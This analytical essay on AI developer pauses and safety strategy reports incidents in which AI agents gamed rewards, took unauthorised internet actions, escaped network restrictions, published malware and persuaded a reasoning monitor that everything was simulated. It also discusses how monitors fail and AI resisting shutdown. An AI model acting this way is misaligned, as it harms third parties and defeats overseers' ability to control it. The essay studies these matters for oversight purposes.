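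Other lapses at Anthropic were closer to cultural. Automated monitors had flagged some of its training environments as flawed, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and overworked reviewers have a reason to believe that an alarm is false. Yet in February other Anthropic staff had noticed a model leaving notes for a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and they took this oddity seriously enough to undo three days of training, so no single verdict on Anthropic's culture fits both cases.

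Anthropic also accepted a reassuring explanation too early. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that let them continue the task. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

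Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but these missed the most worrying of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The model had argued that everything around it was simulated, and its argument led the monitor to the same conclusion. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

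Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Amodei in September that nothing in Anthropic's answers to his earlier questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network logs. Better monitoring might be enough to prevent a repeat if nobody saw the traffic, but if somebody saw it and did not act on it, Anthropic has the same problem OpenAI had in June.

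## Whether a group that notices danger will stop

A group can notice a danger, report it to the right people and carry on anyway. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, raised this problem in 2011 in the discussion under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post about persuading AI researchers to care about safety. He thought that even a project whose researchers cared about safety would need institutions that let it "slow down, or even double back" when it found a design that was powerful but too risky. Without such institutions, its members might press on out of habit, or publish the design and let somebody else build it.

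Shulman also noted that stopping might achieve little, because if a careful team drops a dangerous design for a safer one, someone less worried will probably finish the dangerous one a little later. The length of the delay depends on the careful team's lead. An AI developer whose rivals are three months behind can stop for about three months before they catch up. Shulman pointed out that the first five nuclear powers got the bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the first had four years to itself, but that in science two groups often make a discovery at almost the same time.

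### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

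A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, so when µ is large the most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous. That matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

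s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own AI, while the reward for getting slightly ahead stays the same.

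Knowing more about rivals increases the danger further. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. With e = 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it would accept a 70 per cent chance of disaster for a 30 per cent chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so that the second team can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

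The best of two random teams leads by a third on average, and the best of five by only a sixth. The overall chance of disaster is therefore 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The formulas in the paper also cover teams that know only their own capability. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
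|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams greatly reduces the danger, and eliminates it when there are only two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability. More teams increase the danger, except that when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce it. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

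AI developers publish test results with nearly every release, so their situation is closest to the bottom row. But each team in the game chooses only once, so it can't pause halfway, and it can't make a deal with the others, although Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out. The game also leaves out accidents far smaller than a catastrophe, which give real companies more reason to be careful because they lose money and customers. The knowledge that does harm in the game is about rivals' capability, while Amodei wants embedded assessors to verify their precautions.

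Taken literally, the game implies that closely matched companies that dislike each other will not stop voluntarily. In 2026, however, two such companies stopped voluntarily several times, mostly for a few weeks.

### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had gone ahead with a release that it could have stopped with little loss. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and rash decisions. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

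OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the launch, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against good figures, and the company relied on the figures. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after users complained. In early May OpenAI said that launching had been the wrong decision, and it promised to block future launches based on such impressions even when the figures looked good.

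Competition can't explain much of this, because delaying one update for a few weeks would hardly have made OpenAI fall behind its rivals. The testers lost the argument because they could not say exactly what was wrong. Their managers expected them to prove their case, as the shuttle engineers' managers had. The promise of May 2025 was meant to change that, but it will be tested only when a launch matters more than this one did.

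### What stopped in 2026

| Company and month | Trigger | Who raised it | What stopped, and for how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards | Anthropic's staff | Staff threw away three days of training | Training, from an earlier copy of the model |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Anthropic's staff | Changes to the tasks used in training, for about a month | Testing and repair of existing tasks |
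| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, until OpenAI had checked each kind | Runs without those abilities |
| Anthropic, August | Claude's unauthorised actions during cyber tests | Anthropic's own review and AISI | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Lower-risk reinforcement learning |
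| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model could be very dangerous in cyberattacks | OpenAI named no person or team | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs, other research and products |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got round its internet restrictions | An automated monitor, then a human reviewer | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |
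| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in tests | OpenAI's researchers | The public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff shut the agents down in July only after the break-in at Hugging Face. They then stopped a lot of work at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

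The August pause is harder to interpret because OpenAI gave two reasons for it: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

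OpenAI's commitment doesn't fully explain the two-week pause, which began before OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. The pause was already over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August. Early evidence about Astra may have prompted it. The commitment better explains why OpenAI then held back so much work on Astra. It required the strictest security for anything involving that model, and on 18 August a significant number of training runs and tests were still on hold until they met that standard.

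OpenAI wrote that stopping brought great cost and delays to its frontier research, and estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so the pause may have shifted resources towards safety as well as slowing capabilities. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

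Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that a pause should be long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than last a fixed time. By her measure, two weeks could be enough or far too short, depending on what the company has to fix.

The September pause began with a much smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent that was not supposed to have access to the live internet got around the restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help with a search task. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was meant to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They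 stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

If OpenAI's new rule about pausing within 30 minutes covered this alert, staff paused two hours too late. The delay did little harm this time, but a faster or more hostile agent could do a lot of harm in two hours. Staff had become much better at noticing danger since the summer, but their ability to stop had not improved as much.

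The company's managers then went further than the rule required. They stopped all other training and testing of the most capable models, stopped any use of those models with tools, and permanently abandoned the model involved. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more attacks on its own defences.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the pause. That count must start on 20 September, when staff stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work stopped for less than 11 days.

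OpenAI used the pause well. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws before resuming. But the company both set the condition for resuming and decided that it had been met. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

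OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was the only one of the seven that kept a finished model off the market. It is also the closest parallel to the GPT-4o release, since testers were uneasy beforehand in both cases. With Astra they could describe what was wrong, which may have helped as much as any change in OpenAI's attitude. OpenAI had also learned from the GPT-4o release that users notice a model's bad behaviour within days.

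Anthropic's August pause followed the three break-ins it had found in its own records and an incident AISI reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the same account as the company. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk training tasks still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the filter that blocks escape attempts.

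### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this commitment was part of the company's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which set out the levels and the safeguards each one required.

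On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that framework with one that contains no such pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own plans, which it sets out in a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival.

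Competition was one reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were racing ahead. The race model partly supports this. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. If a company in that position stops alone, a team that may be less careful wins the race.

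Defenders of the change inside Anthropic also had reasons less related to rivals. A company can lose its evidence that a model is safe long before anyone has good evidence that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the model would give much help. If Anthropic had stopped work during those months, governments and rivals might well have concluded that it had raised a false alarm.

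A strict pledge can also distort the judgement it depends on. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would shut down the company's main business, everyone involved has a strong reason to find that it has not. The higher levels of safeguards also seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from the best-resourced government hackers. The defenders thought this was impossible within a couple of years unless the company nearly stopped developing AI, and that staff worked harder towards goals that were difficult but possible.

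Critics replied that a pledge is most useful when it is hard to keep, because a company doesn't need one to take easy precautions. If a company rewrites its pledge as it nears the difficult thresholds, nobody has a reason to rely on its next promise, and rivals may feel free to weaken their own pledges. Regulators could also conclude that companies do not believe their own recommendations. Vaguer wording makes it easier for executives to persuade themselves that continuing is the responsible choice.

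The defenders are right that a threshold can distort the assessment behind it, but dropping the threshold leaves the same people under much the same pressure. Under the new policy, Anthropic judges both how dangerous its models are and how close its rivals are. Both judgements are uncertain, and an executive who wants to carry on needs only one of them to support continuing. The policy provides for outsiders to review the risk reports, which would be a better check if the reviewers also had to say publicly whether they agreed that Anthropic had no meaningful lead.

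Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same main sections as the February version, so the old pledge can't explain the pause. Pledges may still matter for longer pauses. Anthropic's staff could fix most of the August problems in weeks, with new filters and more secure systems. The old framework might have required a pause of years, and nothing in 2026 shows that any developer would voluntarily accept one that long.

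OpenAI kept its pledge and had to apply it to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said from the start it would eventually release the model. Astra was on sale by late September. The pledge therefore seems to have led to some delay and better security, which is roughly what Anthropic achieved without a pledge.

### Culture or public exposure

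The summer's pauses came while many people were demanding them. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for a coordinated slowdown, and B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging them to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry thought the employees' letter led directly to the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars, so they had a reason to reassure investors.

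A company with a strong safety culture would pause after a serious accident, but so would one that only feared for its reputation. The July and August pauses are therefore weak evidence about which kind of company made them. Pauses that happened when nobody outside was watching are more informative.

Anthropic's work in the spring is the best example of a group stopping when it notices danger. In February its staff undid the training that had taught Claude Mythos Preview to write to an imaginary reviewer. In April they froze changes to the training tasks after finding that some training had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and reinstated each one only after repairing it. Product teams also put off most new features while engineers worked on security, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning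 to normal work.

Anthropic later ran an experiment that suggests the repairs were worth the delay. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The version from before this training behaved much better, as did Claude models already on sale.

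Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have asked for the February or April stops, so fear of exposure doesn't explain them well. But the company described them in detail on 31 August, when it badly needed to show that it had been careful. It had no similar reason to mention any occasions when staff asked for a stop and managers refused. The stops were also fairly easy to make, since three days of training is a small loss and a month spent repairing faulty tasks probably improved the product.

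In June, on-call staff at OpenAI found agents using an unauthorised message board and advised that the test could continue. In September, the company stopped nearly all work on its most capable models after a single agent sent some questions to a chatbot. The September incident looks less serious, yet the response was far stronger, which suggests that something at OpenAI had changed in those three months.

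Culture could explain OpenAI's response in September, since people who have seen a small warning turn into a disaster take the next one more seriously. Publicity could explain it equally well. By then OpenAI was telling dozens of organisations about things its agents had done to their systems, and another unreported escape would have been very damaging if it had come out later. The new monitoring and the 30-minute rule had also made the incident much harder to overlook, whatever anyone at the company felt about safety.

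To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know which requests were refused. Suppose staff at each of two companies ask for 20 stops in a year. One company agrees to 15 and announces three of them, while the other agrees to three and announces them all. Outsiders would see three stops at each company. A list of every request, with its date, reason and decision, would show the difference.

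The dates would also help show whether managers agreed to stop because of the company's culture or because of public exposure. If they usually agreed within a day or two of a concern being raised, and did so about as often before July as after it, that would suggest culture. If they mostly agreed after a journalist, a victim or a senator had got involved, or if stops became rarer as public attention faded, publicity was probably the cause.

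How much a group loses by stopping also matters. A manager who delays a faulty product loses little. A much better test would be a stop that lets a rival take the lead and responds to a danger that customers can't see and staff can't yet prove. None of the seven stops of 2026 clearly fits that description, though OpenAI's September pause comes closest.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions by companies. His complaint applies whether publicity or culture caused the pauses. If publicity did, a law requiring companies to report such incidents quickly could produce more pauses, but only for dangers that have already led to an incident. If culture did, the pauses depend on particular people, and Axios listed four senior people in safety and related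 work who had recently left OpenAI.

METR's team at Anthropic probably has enough access to collect the missing list. At OpenAI, no outsider has this task, and the assessors there can't read the Slack messages in which an engineer might ask for a run to stop.

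## Persuading developers compared with doing technical research

The pauses of 2026 depended partly on what the developers' managers and staff believed about the danger. Someone outside the companies might therefore do more good by changing those beliefs than by running experiments. Persuading researchers, setting norms and designing rules are social-side work, meaning work on people and institutions. Direct technical work is research on the safety problem itself, such as finding a better way to detect when a model cheats.

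### Comparative advantage

A job should sometimes go to the group that is worse at it, because the better group would have to give up more of its other work. Economists say that the group that gives up less has a comparative advantage in the job.

Suppose that in a year a safety researcher at a developer can either complete six useful experiments or persuade three influential people to take a danger seriously. An outsider can complete two experiments or persuade two people. The insider is better at both jobs. But an insider gives up two experiments for each person persuaded, while an outsider gives up only one, so outsiders have the comparative advantage in persuasion. With ten researchers in each group, the totals for a year are:

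| How they divide the work | Experiments | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends half the year on each job | 40 | 25 |
| Outsiders only persuade, and insiders do experiments except for the time they need to persuade five people | 50 | 25 |

Specialising produces ten more experiments without reducing the number of people persuaded. But the rates in this example are invented, and different ones could reverse the conclusion. If insiders could persuade nine people a year, perhaps because they have lunch with their colleagues every day, they would give up only two-thirds of an experiment for each person persuaded, and the outsiders should do the technical work. Insiders probably are better at persuading their colleagues, while outsiders are probably better at persuading governments and the public, since they can speak without a company's approval.

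The gain also disappears if insiders do not run the experiments that outsiders give up. A developer's managers might move the insiders to product work instead, and nobody manages both groups.

### A 2011 estimate of persuasion

In 2011 a few participants in a rationality workshop tried to estimate how much good a dollar could do by persuading AI researchers to care about safety. One of them published the result as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They thought blog posts had already persuaded the people who were easiest to persuade, and that the hardest would need years of friendship with someone who cared about safety. They thought many researchers fell between these two groups and might change their minds if good papers on safety appeared in computer science journals.

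Their model assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the key insight behind AGI. Humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The reduction in the risk of extinction per dollar is then

A × R / (100 × C),

where A is the risk from AI if nothing changes, R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, and C is the cost of a paper. The participants guessed that A was 10 per cent and R was 30 per cent. They set C at $100,000, the cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The whole programme would cost $10 million and reduce the risk by three percentage points, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar.

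Multiplying that by the 7 billion people then alive gives 21 expected lives saved per dollar. The post mistakenly gives "a little over two", about a tenth of that, and nobody in the long discussion below it seems to have noticed. The writer was suspicious of even the smaller figure, but thought persuasion would still be an extraordinary bargain unless the model had left out something that made persuasion at least a thousand times less effective.

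Some of the inputs were doubtful. One commenter asked why the risk should be 10 per cent rather than 0.000001 per cent. At the lower figure, saving a life would cost about $480,000, and digging wells in Africa would be a better use of the money. The estimated cost of a paper was probably too low. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI risk, also paid about $100,000 a year for a researcher, but a commenter guessed that only one in two or three of its hires did the work its donors wanted. Another commenter could not imagine what an eleventh paper asking researchers to be careful would add to the first ten.

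### What the estimate left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), objected that making researchers worried does not teach them how to build a safe AI. A safe system might need a completely different design, and the person who would have built the dangerous one might not be good enough to build the safe one. Persuasion might at most make that person give up, and then the next researcher in line would build the dangerous system. He wrote that "all academic persuasion does is buy time", and he did not think it would buy much.

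Persuasion that only makes people stop achieves little until nearly everyone agrees. If a share r of a large field would stop work once they reached the key insight, then on average r/(1 − r) researchers would stop before one carried on. That average is 0.43 with 30 per cent persuaded and 9 with 90 per cent. If each refusal delays the danger by a year, the whole $10 million programme delays it by about five months in the first case and nine years in the second.

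In the same discussion, Carl Shulman said it was too optimistic to assume that every researcher was equally likely to succeed. Commercial or military competition rewards projects that trade safety for speed, so reckless projects are more likely to finish first. If precautions make each of the persuaded 30 per cent half as likely as anyone else to reach AGI first, the chance that the winner is careful falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent.

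A commenter called GuySrinivasan tried to put numbers on the missing considerations. Another team might have the same insight before a careful researcher could turn it into a safe AI, which made persuasion about ten times less valuable. Even with enough time, most persuaded researchers would probably fail. GuySrinivasan guessed that 2 per cent would have a 50 per cent chance of making their system safe, 10 per cent would have a 10 per cent chance, and the rest about a 1 per cent chance. Their average chance is about 2.9 per cent, which makes persuasion about another 30 times less valuable.

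Together, the two reductions cut the estimate from 21 lives saved per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life. Charities that hand out malaria nets need thousands of dollars to save a life, but any plan with even a tiny chance of preventing extinction looks cheap when that chance is multiplied by 7 billion. Shulman pointed out that the same assumptions would also exaggerate the value of having the institute's own team build a safe AI. Another commenter asked for similar estimates for safety regulation and direct technical work, but nobody supplied them. The calculation covers only persuasion, so it is almost useless for choosing between persuasion and research.

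One reader noticed that the 30 per cent figure mixed two groups. It seemed plausible as the share of researchers who would come to believe safety was very important, but much less plausible as the share who would act on that belief.

### Persuaded researchers as recruits

The best reply to Yudkowsky in the thread was that persuaded researchers could join the technical work, not just hesitate. Universities employed far more clever people than the institute ever would, and already had ways of paying them to study whatever interested them. The post's writer added that a careful researcher who reached the key insight should hand the project over to safety experts, which would be possible only if such experts existed.

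The value of recruiting depends on the sizes of the two fields. Suppose 20,000 people work on capabilities and 600 on technical safety, and progress in each field grows with the logarithm of its headcount, so every doubling adds the same amount. Moving 60 people from capabilities to safety then adds ln(660/600), or 0.095, to safety and subtracts only 0.003 from capabilities. Almost all the benefit comes from the extra safety research rather than the delay, so Yudkowsky's complaint about buying time doesn't address the main reason to persuade people. The result would be different if the 60 included several of the few researchers who do the most to advance capabilities.

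Recruits also need something to work on. The 2011 post answered the complaint about the eleventh paper by suggesting papers one step removed from safety, such as analyses of whether a particular way of giving an AI goals would remain stable. Readers of such a paper learn that safety matters by seeing part of the problem solved. In that case, the money spent on persuasion also funds technical research, so it makes little sense to count the two separately.

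### An argument about strategy in 2013

Two years later Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed the institute's strategy with three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to support safety and do something useful about it, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

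Karnofsky argued that the problem was too difficult for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said this would appeal to him more if he could see how everyone could learn to build a safe AI before anyone learned to build a dangerous one. The Foresight Institute's experience also discouraged him because, by his account, it had tried and failed to interest academics in the dangers of nanotechnology.

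In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt described a trade-off between persuading developers and doing technical research. In principle, integrating safety into a design from the beginning requires the least technical work from researchers, but it takes a great deal of outreach to make developers willing to do it. The more technical work researchers do, the later in a project developers can add the resulting methods, and the less anyone needs to persuade them.

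MIRI had just moved from studying strategy to doing technical research. Muehlhauser gave several reasons, including that nobody else seemed likely to do the research. MIRI also chose technical research because it was better outreach. Muehlhauser said it got far more attention from academics and attracted stronger thinkers.

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to present a problem. Amodei thought that if MIRI explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, academics would do the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve half or more of a problem before anyone else would take it up. His example was the problem of designing an AI that would let people press its shutdown button. Steinhardt first proposed a program that stopped whenever it received a certain signal. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a goal could put a hand in front of the button, because it would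 achieve less if someone switched it off. Steinhardt said he understood which problem Yudkowsky cared about only after several more exchanges, even though he was an expert who already took the subject seriously.

MIRI (2014) also published notes on a conversation the following January, in which Steinhardt argued that MIRI's main difficulty with other researchers was cultural. He would have started with badly engineered systems that had caused harm, then pointed out that society increasingly relied on autonomous systems.

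In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt and four co-authors tried that approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It used examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up. Researchers have cited the paper thousands of times, and one of its five problems, reward hacking, became part of developers' daily work. This suggests that Amodei was largely right about explaining problems to academics. However, machine learning was booming by then, so researchers also had more reason to think about such failures than in 2013.

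### Researchers' opinions since 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people worried about AI's long-term dangers. Attendees included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They backed an open letter asking for research on making AI safe and beneficial, which thousands of people later signed. Musk then gave the institute $10 million, which happens to be the cost of 100 papers in the 2011 estimate. That year the institute spent about $7 million of its funds on 37 research projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications.

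In later surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences whether society should give safety research more priority. They also asked how likely it was that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety research | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
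|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Just under half | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% |

Support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's success cannot explain the rise. Outreach and progress in language models may each explain some of it. Researchers who already worried about AI may also have been more willing to answer, although the response rate did not change much.

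The median probability of disaster stayed at 5 per cent throughout. Many researchers seem to have come to see safety as a respectable subject without becoming more afraid. That is probably enough to recruit people to technical work, but may not make them give up a promising design. Using 5 per cent instead of 10 per cent in the 2011 formula would halve the result, to about ten lives per dollar.

The change is easier to see among students. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. It also reports that Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Saphra said academics used to view people who worried about AI as one would view someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In the 2011 thread, a sceptic had offered the institute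 at least $10 for every peer-reviewed paper on AI safety, and doubted that he would have to pay even once in 50 years.

Nobody can say how much of this change outreach caused. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded some influential people, including Musk. In 2011, one commenter had predicted that a single excellent work might be worth a thousand good ones. If so, it was a mistake to divide the cost of persuasion evenly among 100 papers, because most of the effect would come from a few works that nobody could identify in advance.

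### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI tried technical research for about a decade. In 2020 it said that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its priorities would be policy, communications and research, in that order. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it would try to build support for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

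Yudkowsky wrote in 2011 that if persuasion were enough to save the world, he would put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia. His institute later put most of its effort into persuasion, though mainly of governments and the public, because it had lost hope in technical research. Its main argument for persuasion was still that it would gain time, as in 2011, but an agreement among governments could gain far more time than persuading one researcher.

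A reader who welcomed the announcement raised comparative advantage as an objection. MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and such people may not be good at policy. The objection is reasonable, but comparative advantage depends on what else the staff could have achieved. If MIRI was right that its technical research would accomplish almost nothing in the time left, its researchers gave up very little by becoming mediocre advocates. Researchers who are more hopeful about alignment, or who have better access to frontier models, would give up more.

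### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One reason they gave was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (letter reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

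The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among the signers. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026). Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, later put the total at 1,386. In a post that thezvi quotes, she guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers.

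The 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements at AI developers had only 13 signers, six of them anonymous, according to The Hill. The increase in signers by 2026 makes opinion seem to have shifted more than it did. The 2024 signers were accusing their employers and could expect trouble, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter, so their employees risked little by signing it.

The request in the 2026 letter was also weaker than some of its supporters wanted. It was for the means to pace AI development, so a person could sign while believing that no slowdown was necessary yet. Wang described it as a stronger request, for the government to pace development. Still, about one in ten employees publicly accepted that their own industry might have to slow down, and the signers included managers and directors who decide what the companies build. A commenter in 2011 thought outreach should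 concentrate on people in those roles rather than on engineers, who have less control over what a company makes.

### From opinions to conduct

Amodei and Pachocki kept building frontier models after signing the letter, which did not ask them to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but loses by doing so alone. Their conduct therefore doesn't show that they were insincere. But persuading them one at a time may not be enough, because each already agrees and is waiting for the others.

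Earlier letters had even less effect on what developers did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI, a new developer. That May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept training larger models.

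Persuasion can also change people's conduct for the worse. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he and Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because they feared what would happen if a less careful company built it first. Under the 2011 model, both men would have counted as successes. But founding OpenAI added another competitor to the race, which increases the danger in most versions of the race model.

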